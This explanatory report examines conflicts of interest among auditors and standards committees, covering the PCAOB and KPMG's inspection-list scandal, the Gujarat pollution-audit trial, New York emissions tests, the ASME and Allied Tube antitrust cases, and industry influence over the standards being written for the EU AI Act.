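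The audit committee, a group of directors who are not executives, must now hire the auditor, set the fee and oversee the work. Before, managers often did this, so the people who wrote the accounts could replace the auditor who checked them.

Big firms have trouble following even the clear independence rules. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) reports that Deloitte told inspectors it had found 110 possible breaches over 12 months, involving 67 clients, or about 3% of those it audits. In 34 cases the firm or its people had investments in an audit client, and 21 of those involved a member of an audit team. In 12 others a former employee held a senior accounting or reporting job at a client. Deloitte said that none of the breaches on audits it led had impaired its objectivity. The inspectors had not evaluated the reasons for the breaches and cautioned that a high count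 can also reflect good monitoring.

Congress kept the arrangement in which the audited company pays the auditor and the company's own directors make up the audit committee. It asked for a study of whether companies should have to change audit firms periodically, and in 2003 the Government Accountability Office concluded that this might not be the most efficient way to strengthen independence. When the new board raised the idea again in 2011, companies and audit firms objected, and in 2013 the House voted 321 to 62 to forbid the board from requiring rotation. The European Union has required it since 2016, usually after ten years, with extensions. A fixed term weakens the auditor's incentive to please the client because the auditor will lose the fees anyway.

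### The board

Before 2002, the large accounting firms reviewed one another's quality controls. Deloitte approved Andersen's in a review published in January 2002, a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy.

For auditors of listed companies, the Act replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Any firm that audits a listed company must register with it. The PCAOB writes auditing standards, inspects firms and disciplines those that break the rules, under SEC supervision. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least every three years. Exactly two of its five seats go to certified accountants, so the profession cannot have a majority.

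Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory levy, called an accounting support fee in the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). The levy for 2026 was $306 million, of which listed companies owed $280.3 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). Audit firms cannot choose a more lenient inspector, and complaining about an inspector does not reduce a company's levy.

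In the 2025 inspection of Deloitte, PCAOB inspectors reviewed parts of 64 audits. They picked 48 for their risk, 12 at random and four to examine particular topics. Three of the 64 had a Part I.A deficiency, which means the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. In one, Deloitte had tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices that a consumer goods company used to record some of its revenue. A deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong, because inspectors work from the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures and cannot go through the company's books.

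The PCAOB publishes these findings but must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for 12 months. It releases them only if the firm has not fixed the problems by then, which gives firms a reason to fix them.

For each deficiency, the inspectors cite the paragraph of the auditing standard that the firm failed to follow. They can do so because accountants have spent decades agreeing on how to record revenue and what evidence an auditor needs. There is no comparable agreement on how safe an AI model should be or how much testing is enough to show it. If governments set up a PCAOB-style body for AI, as some people propose, its inspectors could check whether an auditor was independent and had done the work it described, but they would find it much harder to show that the work was inadequate.

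### KPMG and the stolen inspection lists

In 2015 KPMG, which had been doing badly in inspections, hired a PCAOB inspector, who brought confidential documents, including a list of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect. A PCAOB employee who wanted a job at KPMG then leaked the 2016 and 2017 lists. KPMG staff used the 2016 list to review the chosen audits and improve the files before inspectors saw them. A KPMG partner reported the leak in early 2017, and the firm then told the regulators and dismissed the people involved. In 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and paid the SEC $50 million in a settlement that also covered cheating by its auditors on internal training exams.

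Sarbanes-Oxley's cooling-off rule for finance jobs covers auditors who go to work for a client, but not inspectors who go to work for an audit firm. Former PCAOB staff may not practise before the board for up to a year, but they can take a job at a firm the day after they leave. A one-year wait before joining a firm would have made the first list nearly useless, but it would not have stopped the later leaks, which came from someone still working at the board.

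The scheme also made KPMG's inspection results a poor guide to its ordinary work for a while. Inspectors look at only a few dozen of a firm's audits a year, so the results are informative only if the firm doesn't know in advance which audits they will choose.

### Has inspection improved audits?

The best evidence on the effects of PCAOB inspections comes from comparing auditors in countries that allowed them with auditors in countries that refused. Phillip Lamoreaux made this comparison for foreign companies listed in the United States in a 2016 paper in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*. Auditors the board could inspect more often warned that a client might fail, reported more weaknesses in clients' controls and allowed less manipulation of earnings. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in 2020 that share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news after inspections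 began, a sign that investors trusted the figures more.

Neither study is a randomized trial, and countries that kept inspectors out may differ in other ways. Still, both suggest that supervision can improve audits even when clients choose and pay their auditors. The improvement probably does not come from companies choosing better auditors, since Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found in 2010 that clients seemed to learn little about audit firms from the published inspection reports.

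Fines cannot explain much of it either. The PCAOB imposed $83.0 million in penalties under Erica Williams, its chair from January 2022 to July 2025, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity 2025 Year in Review*. That was 76% of all penalties in its 23-year history, so the total is about $109 million, roughly twice what Enron paid Andersen in one year. Bad publicity, the cost of redoing work and the PCAOB's power to bar a firm or a partner probably matter more.

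The board's own figures have improved a lot recently. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency at the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
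| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These rates do not describe the average audit, because inspectors mostly choose risky audits and change their focus from year to year. The rate for the first four firms in the table, known as the Big Four, was also low in 2020, at 12%, and rose to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). The rise could be due to worse audits, stricter inspectors or both.

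George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts the latest fall. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), Kramer calculates that the Big Four's drop from 20% to 8% had a 1 in 14,000 chance of being a fluke. The earlier trend pointed to about 14% to 17%. Firms can ask the board to change a draft report and then appeal to the SEC, all in private. EY had the steepest fall, and its report is dated two months after Deloitte's and KPMG's. The PCAOB's chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY. Kramer has no evidence that any of them intervened and acknowledges that he is speculating.

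Several facts weigh against this suspicion. In September 2025, five months before most of the new board arrived, then acting chair George Botic said that preliminary results were better. BDO and Grant Thornton, which have less political influence, improved too. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Some of the improvement is probably real, but outsiders cannot tell how much because the drafts are confidential.

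### The fight over the PCAOB

The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget. A 2010 Supreme Court ruling also allowed the SEC to dismiss members without giving a reason. The SEC removed a chair in 2021, under a Democratic administration, and has replaced all but one of the members since President Trump returned to office in 2025.

Some Republicans want to abolish the board. The first Trump administration proposed moving its work into the SEC, according to Accounting Today's *White House proposes folding PCAOB into SEC by 2022*. In April 2025 a House committee voted 30 to 22 for the same move and for ending the levy, which would leave taxpayers to pay for the work, CFO Dive reported. The House put the plan in its tax bill, but the Senate took it out.

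A new bill, the SEC Reform and Restructuring Act, would close the PCAOB two years after becoming law and move its staff functions, rules and inspections to an office under the SEC's chief accountant. It would keep the levy but let the SEC set the budget directly, according to the Office of Rep. Ann Wagner's *Section-by-Section*. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 28 to 23 on party lines, according to FindKnowDo's *House Financial Services Committee Advances Bills to Restructure SEC*. The bill went on the House calendar in September 2026, and FastDemocracy's *SEC Reform and Restructuring Act* (2026) lists no vote by the full House.

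Supporters of a merger argue that the board and the SEC do overlapping work and that the SEC answers more directly to Congress. The SEC already controls most of what matters, so a merger might change less than either side expects. But a separate board's budget is only for overseeing auditors, while an SEC office would compete for funding with the agency's other priorities.

The PCAOB has become smaller and less aggressive without any new law. The SEC cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million and its chair's pay by 52%, according to CFO Dive. The PCAOB has asked for $350 million for 2027, which the SEC has yet to approve (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In June it proposed dropping its requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control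 Rules*). In August it announced plans to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

Some of these changes may be sensible. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan*, one board member describes the new approach as paying more attention to firms' quality-control systems and reserving enforcement for significant violations. But the levy that protects the PCAOB from the firms it inspects does not protect it from the SEC. If the inspectors do become lenient, audit committees will still choose the auditors, and the auditors will still receive their fees.

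## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: a randomized trial of who chooses and pays

The PCAOB inspects auditors but leaves companies free to choose them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of a more radical remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. The economists ran the trial in 2009 and 2010 with the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. They stopped a randomly selected group of factories from choosing and paying their auditors, and then checked the auditors' work. Because the factories were selected at random, the trial is better evidence of cause and effect than the studies of credit ratings and company audits.

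### A system nobody trusted

In 1995 farmers sued the state for failing to stop factories from dumping waste in an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court then ordered highly polluting plants to have yearly audits, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, supported the trial.) Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the board.

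The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could decertify auditors whose reports were inaccurate. If a plant filed no report, the board could close it or cut off its water and electricity.

Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the board's review of them was mostly a formality. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, and reportedly as little as $200, while proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about $800. At these prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

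### The four changes

The researchers listed 633 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, that seemed to need an audit. They randomly assigned half the plants in each region to a new system. They then collected more detailed data and removed plants that turned out not to need an audit, using the same criteria for both groups. This left 473 plants, 233 under the new system and 240 under the old one.

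The new system changed four things:

- **Assignment:** The researchers picked an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Payment:** Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 per plant from a central pool. The researchers raised the money, so the plants paid nothing.
- **Back-checks:** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges audited a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked.
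- **Pay for accuracy:** In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per plant, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

These changes altered three terms in the formula for when an auditor gains by shading a report. Random assignment cut q, the chance of losing the client, to almost zero, because a plant could not replace an auditor it disliked. Back-checks raised p, the chance of exposure. The higher fee probably raised L, the loss from exposure, since an auditor barred from the scheme would lose better-paid work.

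### How the researchers detected false reports

To find false readings, the researchers needed a second measurement of the same chimney or drain. The back-checks provided this for plants under the new system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the same colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors or giving the results to the board.

The false reporting is easiest to see in the readings for dust from boiler chimneys, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of back-checks fell in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, compared with 59% in the back-checks.

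The back-check readings were widely spread. They would have bunched just below the limit, as the auditors' readings did, if plants had cleaned up just enough to pass or if regulators had set the limit at a level that most plants could just meet. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Some auditors therefore probably made up readings even for plants that would have passed easily, because inventing a narrow pass was cheaper than measuring.

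### Effects on reports and on pollution

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors placed 39% of dust readings just below the limit, while 14% of back-checks fell in that range.

The result is unlikely to be due to more honest or skilled firms volunteering for the new system. Of the 34 audit firms active in the second year, 15 worked under both systems, so the researchers could compare each of these firms with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system.

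The trial provides less evidence about unconscious bias, which Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore considered the main problem in financial auditing. It reduced deliberate fabrication, which was a problem in Gujarat's old system. An auditor who charges less than the cost of sampling knows that the samples are missing. An honest auditor who unconsciously favours a client on a matter of judgment may respond differently to the same reforms.

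About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as a 28% reduction. The researchers belong to J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the estimated fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. Part of the estimated overall reduction comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those plants also did poorly on other measurements.

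The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts in pollution, probably because they were the only ones the board punished severely. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even when auditors reported honestly.

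The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and had benefits of $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

### Which parts worked, and where else they might

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately, but they have indirect evidence on two of them. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend, though the researchers did not randomize the timing of this bonus. Under the old system, auditors were more accurate if one of their client plants had recently had a back-check. This suggests that checking also helps, but the researchers describe the finding as tentative.

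They also argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Paying auditors from a central pool would not stop plants from shopping for a lenient one if they could still choose. With back-checks alone, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of the audit.

Back-checks and pay for accuracy worked in Gujarat because a second team could measure the same pollutant in the same place. A second team could also rerun a fixed test on an AI model, but no instrument can measure whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Random assignment of auditors and fixed fees do not require such a measurement, so they would be easier to copy in AI auditing, but their effects would be harder to judge than in Gujarat.

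Random assignment also needs enough auditors who can replace one another. The trial had 42 audit firms in its first year, and each visit took about a day. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where auditors need a long time to learn about a client, as in financial auditing.

The state's power to punish plants mattered too. In the year before the trial, the board had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants. Even so, about 30% of plants under both systems filed no audit report in the first year, so better auditors could not expose them. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

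### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved a revised system in 2012 but needed the High Court's agreement, which took until 2015. Since then the board's software has assigned auditors to plants at random, so no plant, auditor or regulator decides who audits whom. Plants pay for their audits again, but at a fixed price.

Gujarat was slower to adopt checks on auditors' work. The new guidelines required them, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, but 3ie found that in 2019 board officials were still reviewing the reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suspects the cause was a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. Its account of the revised system does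 not mention paying auditors for accuracy.

The trial tested all four changes together, so its 80% reduction may not apply to a system without back-checks. An assigned auditor has less reason to please the plant but can still save money by not taking samples, and a plant can still offer a bribe.

Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on versions of the system but did not adopt it. They kept rules under a 1986 environmental law that only required plants to certify their own compliance. Neither state had an existing system of outside audits to reform.

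The Government of India's *Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) create a national audit system under the same 1986 law. According to Govindarajan, in *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a designated agency will certify and monitor auditors, who will be assigned audits at random. State pollution boards clearly need the help, since nearly half their posts were vacant in March 2025. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that industries may also hire auditors to check their own compliance. If regulators accepted those reports in place of assigned audits, the original conflict of interest would return.

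### Car inspections in New York

Evidence from car emissions tests also suggests that letting customers choose their tester corrupts results. In New York State, motorists choose and pay the garage that tests their car. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so stations cannot compete by charging less, but they can compete by being lenient. They have reason to, because most also sell repairs and owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year.

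Each additional rival within a fifth of a mile raised a station's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so about one in 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The effect of one extra rival is small, but the first rival had roughly three times as much effect.

Stations with many nearby rivals might pass more cars because they test cleaner ones, so the researchers controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the area. Nearby rivals did not raise pass rates at stations that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities. The effect was also concentrated in cars built before 2001, which are easier to pass by erasing stored fault data. Station locations were not randomly assigned, so this is weaker evidence than a trial, but few innocent explanations would fit all three results.

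Supervision did not remove the problem. State officials made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks in 2010 and revoked the licences of 66 stations. A separate study by Pierce and Snyder, *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found a sharp drop in emissions results at the legal threshold, much like the pattern in Gujarat. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

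### Auditors in global supply chains

Gujarat and New York provide little evidence about the effect of payment on its own, because the customer who paid also chose the examiner. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied a case in which payment and choice were mostly separate. Multinational brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories follow rules on child labour, working hours, fire exits and the like. The brand nearly always decided whether it or the supplier would pay.

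The researchers examined 16,795 audits of 5,819 suppliers in 66 countries, which one large auditing company conducted between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same supplier over time, so lasting differences between factories could not explain the results. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid, about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. They reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before, which fits the familiarity threat in the ISO rules.

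The modest effect of payment is mildly encouraging for Gujarat's current system, in which plants pay auditors but do not choose them. However, the study was not randomized, and nobody repeated the audits to check how many violations the auditors had missed. If auditors missed many violations regardless of who paid, the 8% difference would understate the problem.

Better-trained teams also reported more violations. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the auditing company's courses reported about one more violation per audit than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. That difference was larger than the one associated with who paid.

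## Standards committees made up of interested companies

The auditors in Gujarat compared each chimney's emissions with a limit set by law. In many industries, a private committee sets the limit, and companies whose products must meet it send employees to serve on the committee. A company that can weaken the requirement does not need a lenient examiner, because an honest one will pass its product too. It may also be able to shape the requirement so that a rival's product fails.

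### How a committee reaches agreement

Most technical standards are "consensus" standards. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial points from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not have to be unanimous.

In Europe two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, publish many of these standards. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. A working group of volunteer experts writes a draft, and the experts speak for themselves and their employers rather than for a country. The national bodies then open the draft to public comment, a stage called the enquiry, and normally vote on the final text. Each national body settles its position in a "mirror committee" that follows the European work, and the committee's members see a standard early. In *AI Act and Standardization* (2026),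 for example, Luxembourg's standards office, ILNAS, offers members of its AI committee privileged access to European and international work.

Standards bodies don't usually pay the experts who volunteer on their committees. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, reports that these experts typically cover their own travel and hotels, and that national bodies charge a membership fee. A company that will have to build its products to the standard can treat these costs as ordinary business expenses, but a charity or university gets no commercial return from them. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) told the group that gathering comments while attending meetings was a full-time job, and an expert from another non-profit waited nine months to get access to documents.

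White and Larsson (2025), in *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, argue that academics should take part much more than they do, but that the time required and the habits that keep outsiders away are hard to overcome. Their university, Lund in Sweden, has dealt with part of the problem by supporting membership of the Swedish committee, so that any employee can join.

Standards bodies' rules usually call for openness, meaning that anyone affected can take part, and for balance among the interests represented. EU law requires CEN and CENELEC to encourage participation by small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers. The EU funds one organization to represent each group. Their average yearly grants range from €366,000 for ETUC, the workers' body, to €1.65 million for the small firms' body, and have to cover all their standards work, not only AI. None of the four organizations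 has a vote, and the law sets no limit on industry's share of a committee.

### The boiler code

In the United States, two companies that lost sales because competitors had misused a standard sued, and their cases reached the Supreme Court. The earlier case was *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982).

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a nonprofit that writes engineering codes, largely through volunteers from industry and government. Its boiler code, adopted by 46 states, required every heating boiler to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible point on a gauge, because a boiler that runs dry can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel, a competitor, made a device with a short time delay, because boiling water surges and would otherwise trip the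 sensor when the water level was safe.

In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer, a Brooklyn gas company. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at an insurance company whose controlling shareholder bought McDonnell & Miller within the year. James and Hardin drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer.

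ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, as chairman, so he answered a question he had helped to write. By calling the answer "unofficial", he avoided having to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed it without checking it and sent it on the society's stationery. In the reply, Hardin claimed that a time delay would leave no assurance that the water would stay above the dangerous level. An appeals court later pointed out that this did not follow, because a manufacturer could place the sensor high enough to allow for the delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

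Hydrolevel complained in 1972. ASME's committee replied that the code did not forbid time delays, but added a warning paragraph suggested by James, who was by then the subcommittee's chairman. Customers stayed wary. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in 1974, ASME investigated and concluded that its officials had acted properly. It never discovered James's role in the original letter. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel then sued, but before the trial it sold all its assets except the lawsuit for salvage value.

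Six of the nine justices upheld the verdict against ASME. Five of them held that a standards organization is liable under antitrust law when people acting with its "apparent authority" break that law. A person has apparent authority when outsiders can reasonably believe that the person speaks for the organization. ASME was therefore liable even if it had neither approved the letter nor gained from it. The majority reasoned that only ASME could supervise all its volunteers, and that it would have a reason not to supervise them if it were liable only for acts it had approved.

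Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the three dissenters, replied that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone and could be ruined by one fraudulent answer. The trial court had ordered ASME to pay more than $7 million, while McDonnell & Miller and Hardin's insurance company, which had benefited, settled for $725,000 and $75,000. Powell had a point about this disparity, although the appeals court had already found the award against ASME excessive, and ASME later settled for $4.75 million.

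Powell also believed that an association could not protect itself against this kind of abuse, but ASME had by then shown that it could at least make abuse harder. It had begun to publish all written questions about its codes and the answers, and closer review had already led it to correct a few answers. If ASME had done this in 1971, Hydrolevel would have seen the letter at once instead of hearing about it months later from a former customer.

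James's work at ASME was part of his company's business strategy. In 1973 a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James because of his talent for getting code-writing groups to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products". The executive called this a planned strategy and cited the company's market share of more than 70% as evidence that it worked.

### The packed meeting

James and Hardin had abused an official position, whereas in the other case, *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.*, a company used an ordinary members' vote. The facts below come mainly from the *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed in support of Indian Head.

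Indian Head made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires inside buildings, and Allied made steel conduit. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes the National Electrical Code and revises it every three years. Many state and local governments copy the code into law, and private laboratories use it to decide which products to label as safe. In 1978 Indian Head proposed that the code should allow its plastic conduit. The expert panel responsible approved the proposal in December 1979, and the only remaining step was a vote of the members at the association's 1980 annual meeting.

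Allied and other steel companies agreed to sign up new members just before the meeting to vote against the proposal. Allied alone paid the dues and expenses of 155 people, including employees and sales agents. The proposal lost by four votes. CaseBriefsCo's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*, a student summary, gives the association's membership as more than 31,500. Allied's recruits were only about half a percent of that, but they could decide the result because only members at the meeting voted.

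A jury found that the steel companies had "subverted" the association's process for reaching consensus, and awarded Indian Head $3.8 million. The trial judge overturned the verdict. American companies may lobby the government together, even for laws that would hurt their competitors, without breaking antitrust law. The judge thought this protection applied because the association was "akin to a legislature", since so many governments adopt its code. In their brief to the appeals court, the Justice Department and the FTC answered that the association was a private group whose members were pursuing their own interests. The appeals court reversed the judge, and in June 1988 the Supreme Court upheld that decision by seven votes to two.

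According to LexPlug's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*, the Supreme Court held that a company with an economic interest has no protection when it conspires to influence a private standards association and the harm flows directly from the association's decision. This applies even if governments widely adopt the standard. The ruling soon required the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to send back to trial a similar dispute about a manufacturer's efforts to change a fire chiefs' code.

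Companies may still argue against a rival's product. The Justice Department and the FTC accepted that it would generally be lawful to give a committee accurate information about a competitor's safety problems. The steel companies' offence was buying votes.

This was possible because anyone who paid the association's dues could vote. The panel that approved the plastic conduit belonged to a system that included manufacturers, the electricians' union, contractors, builders, hospitals and testing laboratories. The steel companies lost before the panel but won at the open meeting, so open voting weakened the balance among these groups.

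Antitrust law also does little about standards that are too weak. Hydrolevel and Indian Head were competitors that could show a court the sales they had lost. If every company on a committee prefers a requirement that is cheap to meet, no competitor loses sales and probably nobody sues. The weak standard harms users, patients or job applicants, who may never know that it exists.

### A standard with legal force

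Weak standards are the main worry about the committee that is writing standards for the EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024. The Act puts its strictest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, critical infrastructure and the courts. Their providers, meaning the companies that develop them and put them on the market, must manage risks, use suitable data and ensure accuracy and human oversight. The Act describes these duties in general terms. The risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions must be "acceptable", for example, but the Act does not give a figure. (A separate code of practice covers general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT.)

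Since 1985, legislators have written the essential requirements of EU product laws and standards bodies have filled in the details. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to support a particular law. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI, and the work went to their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21).

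Once a harmonised standard is ready, the Commission assesses it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's *Official Journal*. A company that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat its system as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. The company may comply in some other way, but it must then prove that its method meets those requirements. Most companies will probably follow the standard because it is safer, so what they do to obey the law will depend on what JTC 21 wrote.

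If a harmonised standard listed the steps a company must take to find and reduce bias in a hiring tool's training data, a company that took every step would be presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, even if the tool still ranked women lower than equally qualified men. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in the standards work, made this point to Corporate Europe Observatory. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, acknowledged that standards tend to focus on process, which makes outcomes harder to enforce.

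The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Until now they have mostly dealt with physical safety, such as whether a toy catches fire. The AI Act is the first law to use them to show that companies respect fundamental rights, such as protection from discrimination.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and the committee's secretariat did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory when it asked for one. The group therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee in their profiles or whom others described as members, and added a few from sources such as conference biographies. In January 2025 it published a count of 143 people:

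| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| All others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the 143 members counted, but the Commission puts the membership at more than 200. If the total were exactly 200, the share would be between 39%, if none of the 57 missing people worked for a company or a consultancy, and about 68%, if all of them did. There may also be a bias in who lists their membership online, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect one. Consultants who sell advice on the AI Act have more reason than civil servants to advertise that they help to write its standards.

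The committee as a whole gave no formal reply, though Hallensleben agreed that large corporations usually have more resources than nonprofits. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission acknowledged that industry had a majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that far more civil society experts were taking part than in earlier work on product safety.

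A year later the European Commission gave a different picture, telling the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It relied on a questionnaire that a task group within the committee sent out in March 2025. The membership may have changed, or companies' experts may have been less likely to answer. Some self-employed consultants may also have counted themselves as independent. Outsiders cannot check, because the results are on a platform that only participants can open.

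Neither count measures how much influence the largest technology companies have. Nearly a quarter of the corporate members that Corporate Europe Observatory found, about 13 people, worked for American companies, the same number as came from civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory's better evidence is about who does the work. An official on one national AI committee estimated that about 20 people followed the subject closely and that at most five wrote the standards. Another expert noticed people from seven countries voicing very similar opinions, then realized that they all had the same line manager.

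These two sources are anonymous, and the group that quotes them campaigns against corporate lobbying. But Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organization BEUC, described the same thing on the record. Dornier had seen an expert from one country defend a comment by an expert from another country who worked for the same company. The steel companies had to sign up new members to pack a meeting, but a multinational with offices in several countries can join several national bodies under the normal rules.

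National bodies matter most at the end of the process, because they cast the votes. According to the same investigation, companies made up 56% of the French AI committee, 50% of the British and 58% of the Dutch (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). Two of the 89 members of the British committee came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position the national committee agreed, but has a lot of discretion over how firmly to do so.

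### The fight over ISO/IEC 42001

The longest dispute in JTC 21 was over ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. American technology companies wanted to use it to meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, according to an expert who sat on both JTC 21 and the ISO/IEC committee for AI. Companies that had already adopted ISO/IEC 42001 would then have had little more to do. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard at ISO and IEC and was also editing JTC 21's work on the same subject.

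Opponents objected that ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organization runs its AI work, while the AI Act regulates products. They also objected to its definition of risk. In ISO and IEC's usage, risk means risk to the organization, which can include missed profits. In the Act, it means risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under the ISO definition, a company could in principle have weighed harm to job applicants against its own commercial opportunities.

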